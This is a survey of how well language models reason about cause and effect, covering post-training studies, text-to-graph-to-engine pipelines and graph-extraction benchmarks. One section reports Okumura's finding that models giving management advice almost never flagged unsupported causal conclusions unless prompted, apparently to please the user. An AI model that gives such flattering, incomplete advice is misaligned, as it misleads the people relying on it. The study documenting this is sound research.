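Some researchers think that no amount of reasoning will solve the problem. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) notes that Claude Sonnet 4 called 9.11 larger than 9.9 but could correctly explain how to compare decimals. Zhang argues that transformers learn to describe a rule and to apply it as separate, unconnected skills. On this view, they can only approximate exact operations by completing patterns, and they cannot do symbolic calculation reliably. Zhang expects the problem to persist in larger models and regards chains of thought and external tools as workarounds.

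Two results from 2026 contradict the general claim that language models cannot carry out long chains of exact reasoning. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture in geometry in May, and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In December another internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

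Zhang's evidence came from Llama 2, Claude and GPT-4 models working without tools or explicit reasoning aids. For models that have to answer at once, the gap between explaining a rule and applying it may well be real. The theorems on chains of thought explain why the same kind of network can do much better when it writes out intermediate steps. They also weaken Dziri and colleagues' argument about accumulating errors, because a model that writes out its reasoning can check and revise it.

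But a model's ability to find proofs doesn't show how reliable it is on ordinary questions. A mathematician needs only one correct proof and can use a checker to discard any number of failed attempts, whereas a plant manager asking about tomorrow's shift usually gets one answer and has nothing to check it with.

### What training can change

If the weakness were built into the network, further training shouldn't remove it. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) tested this with a set of training questions called CauGym. A program generated random causal graphs of ten variables, with either realistic or meaningless names, and turned them into seven types of question about interventions and counterfactuals. To score a point, a model had to match the answer key exactly, including a probability to four decimal places, so it could not succeed by guessing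 yes or no.

The researchers first trained an open model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, on a few worked solutions. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts questions and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This stage used 3,500 questions and rewarded only the final answer and its format. The table shows accuracy on the existing CaLM benchmark, for all seven question types and for three of them.

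| Model | Average effect of an intervention | Effect on those who received the treatment | Probability of necessity | All seven types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | 84.0% | 30.0% | 45.0% | 55.4% |
| 14B model, untrained | 59.4% | 21.0% | 1.4% | 27.2% |
| After worked solutions | 63.4% | 15.6% | 78.8% | 51.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 90.0% | 92.8% | 93.5% |

The model's average score on three mathematics tests hardly changed, at 72.7% before and 72.9% after, so it didn't become better at mathematics in general. It apparently learned which calculation a causal question requires.

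However, part of the improvement may come from learning the answer key's conventions. In the researchers' own example, an outcome has a probability of 0.4358 when traffic congestion is low and 0.0511 when it is high, and the two have no common cause. The question is whether, in cases of low congestion, the outcome would have been more likely if congestion had been high. The answer is plainly no, but the key gives yes, with a probability of 0.3847, so a model that read the question correctly would be marked wrong. If other questions of this type follow the same pattern, o3's 30% is weak evidence about its reasoning.

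The probability of necessity raises a similar problem. As the asbestos example showed, ordinary probabilities often give only a range for it, so an exact answer needs an extra assumption or a rule about which end of the range to report. A few worked solutions raised the 14B model's score from 1.4% to 78.8%, which looks more like the model learning a convention than gaining a new ability.

CauGym's other tests provide better evidence of real learning. One contains only questions that require adjusting for a common cause, such as busy weeks that lead to both overtime and breakdowns. The model scored 39.2% after training on the worked solutions and 86.5% after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model nearly 50 times larger, scored 40.7%. The 14B model had already seen the answer key's conventions in the worked solutions, so they are unlikely to explain its improvement. It also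 kept most of its accuracy when the researchers rephrased the questions, added irrelevant information or removed the sentence naming the type of calculation. However, its training questions came from a generator copied from the benchmark's, and a model can learn patterns specific to a generator, as Clarke and colleagues found with CLadder.

The training that companies give their chatbots may also contribute to these errors. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 six reports about companies that use AI. In one, a firm's report-writing time fell by 40% after it adopted AI, but the firm had improved its workflows at the same time. None of the reports justified a causal conclusion. Half of the prompts asked the model to examine the data academically, and the other half asked for advice to management.

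A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a common cause or the lack of a comparison group. Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of academic answers were cautious, but only 6.7% to 18.3% of advice was. Nearly all the cautious advice came from one report, where the manager asked how to judge the matter. In the other five, the manager wanted a recommendation or help presenting one, and only 1 response in 200 was cautious. When Okumura then sent a one-line request to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, 71.4% to 100% of the incautious answers became cautious.

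So the models could identify the problem but usually didn't mention it unless asked. Okumura suggests that this comes from training that rewards helpful answers. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, since it includes no model without such training. The academic prompt also asked explicitly about causal relationships, so the comparison may show only that models discuss causality when a prompt mentions it. Claude Opus 4.7 graded all the answers, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of the grades by hand and agreed with 90% of them.

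The same pressure could affect how models net opposing effects. A manager who describes longer hours and more breakdowns and then asks for a recommendation invites a definite answer, even if the information doesn't support one. Okumura's reports didn't include opposing effects, so this is a guess.

### Deduction or unstated premises?

Models that can prove hard theorems can still give careless causal advice, and any explanation has to account for both. One possibility is that causal questions require the solver to supply more of the assumptions. A theorem comes with exact definitions and explicit assumptions, while everyday descriptions leave much of this out. If the factory text had mentioned only that the plant buys from "the north or the south supplier", the reader would have to decide whether both could deliver on the same day. The text also doesn't rule out a hidden link between, say,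 the weather and the choice of supplier. A model may reason perfectly from its premises and still get the wrong answer because it chose the wrong premises.

The double-counting experiments support this view. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost perfect when the prompt gave the exact dependence between reports and much less accurate when it described the dependence in words, although some of that drop was unavoidable without the figures. Okumura's results also support this view. The advice managers wanted assumed, without saying so, that AI had caused the reported change. In the five reports where managers asked for a recommendation or help presenting one, the models almost never questioned that assumption until prompted.

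Models can get better at noticing missing information. One CauGym test removes two necessary pieces of information from each question and lets the model answer that it lacks them. Reinforcement learning raised the 14B model's score from 51.9% to 86.5%. But the prompt included a warning that information might be missing, and a manager's question normally wouldn't.

Unstated premises don't explain all of these errors. The reversed stories stated every causal link, and GPT-4o still got them wrong. Claude Haiku 5.5 had all the numbers it needed but treated copies of a report almost as if they were independent reports. GPT-5.4 also failed on most ReplaySCM problems, although searching for rules that fit, as that task requires, is harder than working out what given rules imply.

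The evidence therefore suggests that different models have different weak points. Small models, and models that answer without reasoning first, often make errors even when the problem is fully specified. The strongest reasoning models of late 2026 rarely do, at least on the calculations that researchers have tested, and their remaining errors seem to come more often from misjudging what a text leaves unsaid. A direct test would give a model the same problem twice, once with every assumption written out and once as a plant manager would describe it. The double-counting follow-up comes close to this test for dependent evidence, but none of the experiments described here does so for exclusive conditions or opposing effects.

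## How does a pipeline from text to causal graph to symbolic engine work?

Before a program can calculate anything about the factory, someone has to write down whether both suppliers can deliver on the same day, whether storms affect the road, and how a breakdown changes output. In a pipeline, a language model does this work, which people did by hand for decades.

### Hand-coded maps and Pearl's engine

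In *Structure of decision*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod and his colleagues turned political documents into graphs (Axelrod, 1976). Axelrod called them cognitive maps because the graphs represent a decision maker's stated beliefs about a problem. Coders broke each document into short assertions, each with a cause, an effect, and a positive, negative or neutral link. They merged assertions about the same cause and effect, joined the results into one graph, and worked out the total effect of each policy option. The cases included the deliberations of the British Eastern Committee in 1918. The book printed its coding rules in full so that other researchers could repeat the work.

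The method predicted that a consistent decision maker would choose an option with a positive total effect, but it could not rank two such options. Its maps recorded beliefs, so a map could match a speech perfectly even if every causal claim in the speech was false. The same is true of a graph that a model extracts from a plant manager's memo.

The engineer Bart Kosko later gave the links weights between −1 and 1, which makes a fuzzy cognitive map. His first one described the prospects for peace in the Middle East, based on a 1982 newspaper piece by Henry Kissinger. In *The Agentic Leash*, Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026) had language models draw such a map from a later article about AI that Kissinger wrote with colleagues.

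The half of the pipeline that does the calculation has a different origin. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) describe an "inference engine" that takes three inputs: assumptions in the form of a causal graph, a question, and data. If the assumptions are sufficient to answer the question, the engine produces an *estimand*, a formula for calculating the answer from data, and applies it to the data to get an estimate. In their example, the question is how a drug affects lifespan, and the estimate is a 30% increase, plus or minus 20%.

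The engine should stop and report failure if no formula exists for answering the query, according to *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019). Pearl's engine also measures how well the data fit the assumptions.

In the book's diagram, the researcher's knowledge sits in a dotted box outside the engine because it stays in the researcher's head. A pipeline puts a language model in that box and usually replaces the data with numbers from the text, so it has no independent data to test the graph against.

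### From text to graph

The builders of a pipeline first choose a *schema*, the kinds of variable and link that a graph may contain. Causal Map's guidance on coding interviews gives the example of one person who ate less and felt lethargic, and another who began to eat adequately and felt livelier. Most established methods would code both statements as a single link from the amount eaten to energy level. A schema that contained only events would record two unrelated links, and the graph would allow someone to eat less and eat adequately at the same time. The same problem arises with the factory's suppliers, so the schema needs variables with several mutually exclusive values.

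A schema can also forbid links. *Neuro-Symbolic Causal Chain Extraction from Industrial Maintenance Narratives with Hard Constraint Enforcement* (Mohammed, 2026) defined eight types of node for maintenance notes and eleven links that engineering principles rule out. A search over the model's candidate outputs rejected any chain with a forbidden link. Every extracted chain obeyed the rules, but such rules can't add missing links, and the system found only 80% of the items it should have found.

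Next, the model extracts the variables and arrows. The simplest way is a single prompt, such as one in *iTAG* (2026). The model receives a text and a list of concepts, and returns a grid of zeros and ones with a row for each cause and a column for each effect. For the storm, the power cut and the road closure, in that order, the correct grid is:

```
0 1 1
0 0 0
0 0 0
```

The prompt warns against confusing correlation with causation, using the example of hot weather, which raises both ice cream sales and drownings. But it also asks the model to use common sense in addition to the text. For the factory text, that could lead the model to draw an arrow from the power cut to output, which the text doesn't support. The grid also can't record probabilities or the rule by which several causes combine.

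Panda and colleagues split the work into three prompts. The model first lists all the nouns and replaces pronouns with the things they refer to. It then keeps only the nouns that can increase or decrease and that have a causal connection to another such noun. Finally, it checks every pair (36 for the factory's nine variables) for a verb that links the two, and quotes the passage as evidence. The quotations let a reviewer check each arrow quickly, but a missed arrow has no quotation, so the reviewer has to reread the text to find it.

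Some texts need more steps. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) describes a hospital project that builds a separate causal graph for each patient, using five calls to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The graphs are mainly meant to include enough variables to adjust for common causes of the treatment and the outcome. The team checked the graphs on a screen that also showed the model's reasoning and the patient's timeline.

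The pipeline then has to merge different names for the same thing, such as "power cut" and "outage" in the same memo. If the graph has an arrow from the storm to the outage and another from the power cut to spoiled food, no path leads from the storm to spoiled food, and the engine will report no effect. Merging too much also causes errors. If "power cut" and "road closure" both become "disruption", the graph can no longer represent a day with only one of them.

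Panda and colleagues also merged two whole maps that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 had drawn from the same article. The maps had 15 and 20 concepts and the merged map had 24, so they shared only 11. Each merged weight was the average of the weights in the two maps, with a missing arrow counted as zero, so an arrow that only one model found stayed in the map at half strength. Averaging in this case is a compromise between two incompatible claims, since the article either describes the link or doesn't.

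### Checking the graph

Programs can check some properties of a graph without reading the text. *From Document Layout to Causal Topology* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents TCR-Agent, a system for questions about sequences of events. A language model extracts dated events and causal links, with a reason for each link. Events that merely happen at the same time stay in the graph without an arrow between them. A program then puts the events in order, resolves conflicts between dates, and makes sure no path of arrows leads back to its starting point.

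The product formula for probabilities only works on a graph without loops, but real systems often have loops. In the factory, a breakdown today might lead to overtime tomorrow, which raises the chance of another breakdown. The usual solution is to give each day its own variables, so that every arrow points forward in time. Fuzzy cognitive maps instead allow loops and run the system until it reaches a stable state or a repeating cycle. The map of the Kissinger article ended in a cycle of four states, which Panda and colleagues interpreted as a prediction that generative AI will grow in waves.

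Other automatic checks can confirm that the probabilities of mutually exclusive values add up to 1 and that every variable has a probability for each combination of its causes, but not that the graph matches the text. Some pipelines use a language model again to check this. In *IFDNS* (2026), the model repeatedly grades its own causal statements on five criteria, including completeness and faithfulness to the original, and rewrites them. This may catch careless mistakes, but a model that misinterpreted a sentence once may do so again.

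### Adding numbers and translating the question

The factory text contains all the probabilities an engine needs, but most texts don't. Panda and colleagues have the model weight each link by its verb, so that stronger verbs give stronger links. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) uses the model in place of a human expert to estimate the missing probabilities, then refines the estimates with whatever data exist. Both methods let the model's prior knowledge back into a calculation that was supposed to rest on the text, so a well-designed pipeline records where each number came from.

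The pipeline also has to translate the question. "The lights are out, so is the road closed?" is about an observation, while "If an electrician turns off the power, will the road be closed?" is about an intervention. If the pipeline confuses the two, the engine will answer the wrong question, even if its calculation is correct.

There may also be several correct translations. In the factory graph, P(road | storm, power) equals P(road | storm), because power gives no further information about the road once the weather is known. A text comparison against one expression would mark the other wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (2026) instead uses a symbolic checker that applies the rules of probability and of interventions to models' expressions.

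TCR-Agent turns a phrase such as "if the event had not occurred" into a target event and an operation on the graph. One operation removes the event, and the other cuts its arrows. Yang and colleagues call cutting the arrows equivalent to Pearl's intervention, but their formula deletes the arrows *out of* the event, while Pearl's deletes those *into* it. Cutting the outgoing arrows suits a question about what would have happened without the storm, because it removes the storm's consequences. It doesn't suit the electrician's question, because the power cut has no outgoing arrows in the factory graph. The operation would change nothing, and a probability engine would still return 0.39.

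### Four kinds of engine

**Graph criteria.** Some questions can be answered from the arrows alone. Pearl's d-separation criterion extends the rules for chains, common causes and colliders to whole graphs. Two variables are independent, given what we know, if every path between them is blocked. Knowing the middle variable of a chain, or a common cause, blocks the path it lies on. A collider blocks its path unless we know its value or the value of something it affects.

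A related test, the backdoor criterion, identifies which variables to adjust for when estimating the effect of X on Y. A backdoor path is one that begins with an arrow into X, for example from a common cause of X and Y. The solver needs a set of variables Z that blocks all such paths and contains no effects of X. Then:

P(Y | do(X)) = sum over all z of P(Y | X, z) × P(z)

Pearl and Mackenzie give an example with heart attacks. Among women, 5% have a heart attack without a certain drug and 7.5% with it. Among men, the figures are 30% and 40%. The population is half women and half men, so the formula gives 17.5% without the drug and 23.75% with it, which means the drug is harmful. But women are more likely to take it. If two thirds of women and one third of men do, the raw rates are 21.7% without the drug and 18.3% with it, and the drug looks protective.

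If no measured set of variables blocks the backdoor paths, a program can try *do-calculus*, a set of rules for rewriting expressions about interventions in terms of ordinary probabilities. In one of the book's diagrams, an unmeasured gene influences both smoking and cancer. If smoking causes cancer only through tar, the program can still calculate smoking's effect on cancer from the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer. If the rules produce no usable expression, the program stops and reports failure, which is more useful than an unsupported number.

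**Probability calculation.** To return a number, an engine also needs the probability of each variable for every combination of its direct causes. It then multiplies and adds these probabilities as in the storm calculation. They can be supplied as a table for each variable or as a short program. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a model reads a scenario, lists the hidden factors, the observations and the question, and writes a program in the WebPPL language. The resulting probabilities all come from running the same program, so they can't contradict one another as a model's separate answers can.

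**Constraint solving.** A constraint solver takes facts and rules and finds the combinations of values that satisfy all of them. Given the rule that exactly one supplier delivers each day, it would find no solution in which both suppliers deliver late parts on the same day. It doesn't calculate how probable each combination is.

IFDNS turns causal statements into logical implications and has a program derive further ones. This approach suits rules without exceptions better than ordinary causal claims. If a pipeline encoded the storm's effect as "if there is a storm, the power fails", it could conclude that there is no storm whenever the power is on. But in the factory example, there is a storm on about 10% of the days when the power stays on.

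**Sign propagation.** If a text gives only the direction of each effect, an engine can combine the directions by Wellman's rules, which mark the combined effect of a positive and a negative path as unknown ("?"). A fuzzy cognitive map instead multiplies the value of each cause by the weight of its link at each step, adds the results, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a model read that overtime lengthens the day and causes breakdowns, and gave the links from day length and breakdowns to output weights of +0.5 and −0.5. With both causes fully active, the sum is zero, as if neither had happened. The model may have extracted the text's claims correctly, but the engine cancels the two effects without evidence that they are equal in size.

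The table shows what each kind of engine can conclude about the factory.

| Engine | What it needs | Power cut and road closure | Overtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph criteria | Arrows | Dependent until the weather is known | Affects output by two paths |
| Probability calculation | Arrows, probabilities and combining rules | Both happen on 6.2% of days | Expected output of 94.08, against 95 without it |
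| Constraint solving | Facts and rules | Can happen on the same day | Output is either 112 or 0 |
| Sign propagation | A sign for each arrow | Each makes the other more likely | Net effect unknown |

### The factory text as a program

The pseudocode below follows the notation of ProbLog, a language for logic programs with probabilities. A number before a double colon is the probability that the statement after it is true.

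```
0.2  :: storm
0.6  :: power_cut     if storm
0.05 :: power_cut     if not storm
0.5  :: road_closed   if storm
0.05 :: road_closed   if not storm

0.6 :: supplier(north) ; 0.4 :: supplier(south)
0.1 :: late           if supplier(north)
0.3 :: late           if supplier(south)

choose overtime: yes or no
0.16 :: breakdown     if overtime
0.05 :: breakdown     if not overtime
hours  = 112 if overtime,  100 if not
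output = 0 if breakdown,   hours if not

ask: P(power_cut and road_closed)
ask: P(late)
ask: expected output, for each choice of overtime
```

According to a tutorial from KU Leuven, whose researchers develop ProbLog, any causal network of yes-or-no variables can take this form. The engine returns 0.062 for the power cut and road closure, 0.18 for a late part, and an expected output of 94.08 with overtime and 95 without. ProbLog also has a decision mode, in which the user marks facts such as overtime as choices and gives each outcome a value.

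Observations and interventions are small changes to the program. To observe a power cut, the user adds it as evidence, and the probability of a closed road rises to 0.39. To represent the electrician, the user deletes both power_cut lines and adds the power cut as a fact. The program then contains no link between the lights and the weather, so the probability of a closed road stays at 0.14.

The semicolon between the suppliers makes them mutually exclusive, because ProbLog allows at most one of the options it separates to be true. If a model got this one punctuation mark wrong and wrote the suppliers as separate statements, the engine would treat them as independent. It would then include days when both deliver and days when neither does, and return 0.173 for a late part, an error a person might also make in combining the probabilities.

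The rule for output matters just as much. Suppose the model misread the sentence about breakdowns and made each one subtract 100 units instead of reducing the day's output to zero. Expected output would be 112 − 16 = 96 with overtime and 100 − 5 = 95 without. Every variable, arrow and probability would still be right, but the engine would recommend overtime because of the same false gain of one unit that comes from subtracting 11 from 12.

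### When an arrow is missing

Now suppose the model leaves out the arrow from the storm to the road but keeps the road's overall probability. The two road_closed lines become one:

```
0.14 :: road_closed
```

The engine now returns 0.16 × 0.14 = 0.0224 as the probability of a power cut and a road closure on the same day. The answer is correct for this program, and an automatic check of the graph's form would find no error, because the graph has no loops and every variable has its probabilities. The 14% figure for road closures is also accurate.

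This mistake is easy to make with a longer text. A memo might describe the effect of storms on the power supply in one paragraph and mention in another that the road closes about one day in seven. Nothing in the second paragraph alone would lead a model to draw the arrow.

According to Pearl and Mackenzie, leaving out an arrow is a definite claim that changing one variable would not change the other if the other's direct causes stayed fixed. If the graph has no arrow from the storm to the road, the engine therefore calculates as if the storm had no direct effect on the road.

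With a log of past days, Pearl's engine could detect the mistake. The graph implies that the road closes equally often with and without a power cut, but in the log, it would be closed on 39% of days with a power cut and about 9% of days without one. A pipeline that works only from a text has no log, but it could check whether the numbers in the text also appear in the program. The factory text gives a probability of 0.5 for a closed road in a storm, so a program without that figure is probably missing something. This check would catch the error here, but not in a text that describes the link without numbers.

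### Cora

Kalyanpur, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Inference over Unstructured Data*, asked GPT-4 what would happen to bond yields in an emerging economy with falling growth and high inflation. They report that GPT-4 treated mutually exclusive conditions as though both could hold and cancel each other out, and treated closely linked factors as independent. Elemental Cognition built Cora, a research assistant for medicine and finance, in response to errors of this kind. The example is a single answer chosen by the makers of a competing product, so it illustrates the errors but can't show how common they were.

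Cora does much of its extraction before anyone asks a question. Small language models read a large collection of documents and record relationships, each with a subject, an object and qualifiers such as time or manner. One record from a medical text is that the protein IL-33 activates the NF-κB signalling pathway by binding to a certain receptor. Another step merges different names for the same thing by linking them to entries in outside databases.

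When a user asks a question, a language model identifies its main concepts, and a search program looks for causal paths between them. For a question about falling growth, high inflation and bond yields, the program searches forward from the first two and backward from bond yields. It uses A*, a standard path-finding method, with a language model estimating which partial paths are worth extending. Cora's search favors longer paths because they explain more of the mechanism. Each link comes with the passage that supports it. The model's prior knowledge still affects which links the search finds, so a documented but unusual path could be missing from the graph.

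Cora then translates the links into a small vocabulary. A *quantity*, such as GDP, can rise or fall. A *state*, such as high inflation or a new tariff, either holds or doesn't. One quantity can influence another directly or inversely, and a state can trigger a change in a quantity or another state. In these terms, overtime is a state that triggers a rise in running hours and in the risk of a breakdown. The vocabulary comes from qualitative process theory, a method for reasoning about rises and falls without exact numbers.

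The result is a logic program, which runs on an engine built around constraint solvers such as Clingo. Kalyanpur and colleagues describe the netting step only in general terms, as reasoning that accounts for the correlations between factors and their weights. A language model then turns the engine's record of its deductions into an explanation.

Users can remove links, merge variables, change weights or fix a variable at a chosen value, and then run the engine again. This is probably Cora's main advantage in a case like overtime, because a user who doubts a weight can change it and see whether the conclusion about the net effect changes. The published evaluation covered medical questions and measured mainly whether the answers had relevant claims and real citations, so it didn't test how well Cora works out the net result of opposing effects.

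TCR-Agent differs in the last step, where a program turns the edited graph back into text and the language model checks that text against the original documents before writing the answer. This lets the model correct errors in the graph, but it can also override a graph that was right. Yamin and colleagues found that when GPT-4o received the story along with its graph, it lost all the improvement it had gained from using the graph alone.

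### A language model in front of a rule-based parser

Cora and TCR-Agent use language models to do the extraction. *LLM-Augmented Symbolic NLU System for More Reliable Continuous Causal Statement Interpretation* (Lian and Forbus, 2025) instead uses CNLU, an older program that parses sentences with hand-written grammar rules and a large dictionary of meanings. CNLU's output uses concepts from a database of more than 700,000 facts, so a reasoning program can use it directly. But CNLU handles only a narrow range of English, so Lian and Forbus used Phi-4, a small Microsoft language model, to widen that range.

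One of Phi-4's two tasks was to rewrite each sentence in a fixed pattern that compares one thing with another. For example, it turned a sentence about gas particles slowing down when the gas cools into "Particles that are in cooler gas move more slowly than particles."

The other task was to help fill gaps in the dictionary. If CNLU had no suitable meaning for "closer", the system tried "close", then the opposite, "farther", and then "far", until it found a meaning connected to distance. Phi-4 supplied the opposites, judged whether each meaning fitted the sentence, and decided whether the word meant more or less of the quantity. From 282 training sentences, the system added 28 dictionary entries, all of which Lian and Forbus considered reasonable.

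The systems were tested on 81 science statements, such as one linking slower particles to lower temperature. They had to list the quantities in each statement and whether each quantity went up or down. On a scale of 0 to 100, CNLU alone scored 11.8, the hybrid 30.9, and Phi-4 alone 87.9.

The hybrid found only about 35% of the quantities, compared with 90% for Phi-4, but it got the direction right for about 91% of those it found. Some of the rewriting made sentences worse. "More people need more resources" was already simple enough for CNLU, but Phi-4 changed its meaning by turning it into "People that are more in number need more resources than people".

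Phi-4's score may be inflated, since the test statements had been on the web for years and were probably in its training data. But it may also have unfairly lost credit on at least one statement, which said that convection on the early Earth was faster "and so" plate tectonics was faster. Phi-4 named convection as the cause, which is the more natural reading, but the answer key gives the Earth's age.

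The scoring also ignored which quantity was the cause, so a system could get full marks with every arrow reversed. The experiment tested only the first half of a pipeline and did not pass the results to a reasoning engine. Phi-4 alone did far better on that half, but some of its output would have been useless to an engine. In one case it combined several effects of a gentle slope into a single quantity, "speed-erosion-availability-water", which matches nothing in the database.

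## How accurately do models extract causal graphs from text?

The test of Phi-4 didn't check the direction of its arrows, but other studies do, and their results depend heavily on the text. The best models of early 2026 often get the whole graph right from short descriptions that state every link. When given full academic papers, models from 2025 found fewer than a third of the arrows that the papers' authors drew, by the strictest count.

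### How researchers score a graph

Researchers usually compare the model's arrows with a reference graph. Precision is the share of the model's arrows that are in the reference graph, and recall is the share of the reference arrows that the model found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The factory's nine variables allow 72 arrows. A model that drew all of them would have perfect recall, but only seven would be right, so its precision would be 0.10 and its F1 0.18.

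Suppose a model draws six of the seven correct arrows, adds none, and misses the one from overtime to breakdown. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.86 and its F1 is 0.92. Without that arrow, the engine has to use the same breakdown risk for every day. Overtime then raises expected output by 12% at any risk, because its only effect is to lengthen the day. At a risk of 5%, the engine calculates 106.4 units with overtime and 95 without, so it recommends overtime. The correct figures are 94.08 with overtime and 95 without, so it should have recommended against it.

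Missing the arrow from the supplier to the late part would also give an F1 of 0.92, but it wouldn't affect the answer to the overtime question. F1 counts every arrow equally, while a particular question usually depends on a few of them.

Exact graph recovery is the share of texts for which every arrow is right, so both graphs would count as failures. This share falls quickly as graphs grow. If a model got each arrow right 95% of the time, independently, and never invented one, it would recover a seven-arrow graph 70% of the time and a 37-arrow graph 15% of the time. Real errors probably cluster in confusing texts, which would make exact recovery somewhat more common than in this example.

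Some studies also report the structural Hamming distance, which is the number of missing, invented and reversed arrows. Dividing it by the number of possible arrows can make a useless graph look good. For a factory graph with 7 of 72 possible arrows, an extracted graph with no arrows has a distance of only 0.10, where 0 is perfect.

Every measure also needs a rule for what counts as a match. *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024) uses a sentence about fishermen seeing many blue mussels settle on turbine structures. In the reference link, the structures increase the number of mussels. A model might word the cause and effect differently, turn the increase into a decrease, or make the mussels the cause. A strict rule counts all three as errors, even though different wording may do no harm, while a reversed arrow would give any engine the wrong causal direction.

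### Short texts

System dynamics, a method for modelling systems with feedback, uses causal loop diagrams. These are causal graphs that may contain loops and whose arrows carry plus or minus signs. In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, Leitch (2026) had models draw these diagrams from short passages. Passing a test required exact graph recovery, with every variable, arrow and sign matching the reference.

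Of the 53 tests, 24 simply described a system from a field such as ecology or public health. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all 24, GPT-5.1 passed 23 and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 21. The hardest of these had a cause that acted through an intermediate variable the text only implied.

Some of the other tests set a maximum number of links. Commercial models exceeded the limit in 33% of these tests, and open models running on a local computer exceeded it in 49%. In eight tests, the model had to extend an existing diagram without changing any of its links, as a pipeline must if it builds a graph one document at a time. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all eight, but OpenAI's o4-mini passed only one.

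Results on clean stories are also good, though they come from older models. *NoisyCausal* (2026) compared model-made graphs with the known graphs behind 1,000 generated examples. GPT-4 had an F1 above 0.85 on clean text and remained accurate under moderate noise, while smaller Llama models did much worse as noise increased. GPT-4o also did well on the chain-shaped stories of Yamin and colleagues.

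Text that people wrote for other purposes is harder, partly because readers disagree about what it claims. For Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *PubMedCausal*, pairs of trained annotators read 30,000 passages of two to five sentences from medical abstracts. They agreed on whether a passage contained a causal relation 90% of the time. But about 87% of the passages contained none, so two people guessing at those rates would often agree too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

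kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators' kappa was 0.48, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 81% of passages. Their kappa was 0.61 for judging whether a relation was explicit or only implied. When both marked the same relation, they mostly chose the same words for the cause and the effect, so the main disagreement was over whether a passage made a causal claim.

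Some of the cases the annotators agreed on are also debatable. In one, they counted the mild side effects of a medical examination as the cause of the researchers' decision to recommend it. The side effects are a reason for the recommendation, but a symbolic engine would treat the link as one event producing another.

Kunle-John and colleagues tested only open models. The best extraction F1 was 0.68, from a model with 32 billion parameters, under scoring that accepted causes and effects with approximately the right meaning. Prompted models also reported causation too often. When Llama 3.3 70B reported a causal relation in a passage, it was right only 30% of the time. Newer commercial models might do better.

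### Whole documents

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) reports the most demanding test of extraction, which uses 292 full academic papers that each contain one main causal loop diagram. The researchers removed the diagram and explicit references to it, then asked ten models to rebuild it from the remaining text. The papers average about 40,000 characters, and the diagrams average 25 variables and 37 arrows. The prompt included the number of variables, because the same text could support a diagram with five variables or one with fifty.

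On this benchmark, called ReCITE, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average F1, 0.535. The newest models tested date from December 2025. This F1 is more lenient than one for arrows alone because it combines variables and arrows, gives partial credit, and counts an arrow as valid if the text supports it, even if the diagram doesn't contain it. Saklad and colleagues also report a strict score for arrows alone, and a score for arrows when the prompt listed the correct variable names.

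| Model | Headline F1 | Arrows only, strict | Arrows only, names given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.297 | 0.551 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.510 | 0.253 | 0.520 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.501 | 0.275 | 0.538 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.460 | 0.226 | 0.502 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.266 |

Results from Saklad and colleagues suggest that much of the difficulty lies in choosing the same variables as the text's author. They conclude that finding the variables isn't the main difficulty, because giving DeepSeek-R1 the variable names raised its score only from 0.460 to 0.502. But the first score covers variables and arrows, while the second covers arrows alone. On the strict arrow score, the names more than doubled R1's result, from 0.226 to 0.502. This comparison is rough, since a language model judged the matches in one case and a program did in the other. Even with the names, Claude Opus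 4.5 found only about half of the arrows.

All ten models scored worse on the main task than a blank graph would have, as measured by structural Hamming distance. The diagrams have 37 arrows on average, so a blank graph would average 37 errors. The models had between 47 and 58.5.

The models almost never reversed an arrow. About 88% of Claude Opus 4.5's arrows had some support in the text, but only a third were in the paper's diagram. A long paper makes many more causal claims than its diagram shows, so ReCITE partly tests whether a model selects the claims the author thought important. Extra arrows that the text supports may not harm a symbolic engine's results. Missing arrows are a bigger problem, and by the strict count the best models missed about seven in ten of the diagram's arrows.

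The text of one paper on farming in China's Qinba Mountains says that sunshine, rainfall and arable land are basic conditions for agriculture, and the paper's diagram has an arrow from each to grain output. DeepSeek-R1 left sunshine and rainfall out of its graph, though it mentioned rainfall in its reasoning. It included arable land but linked it to cash crops. An economist who read the same paper found all three causes and linked them to household income, a broader outcome that the diagram reaches through further steps.

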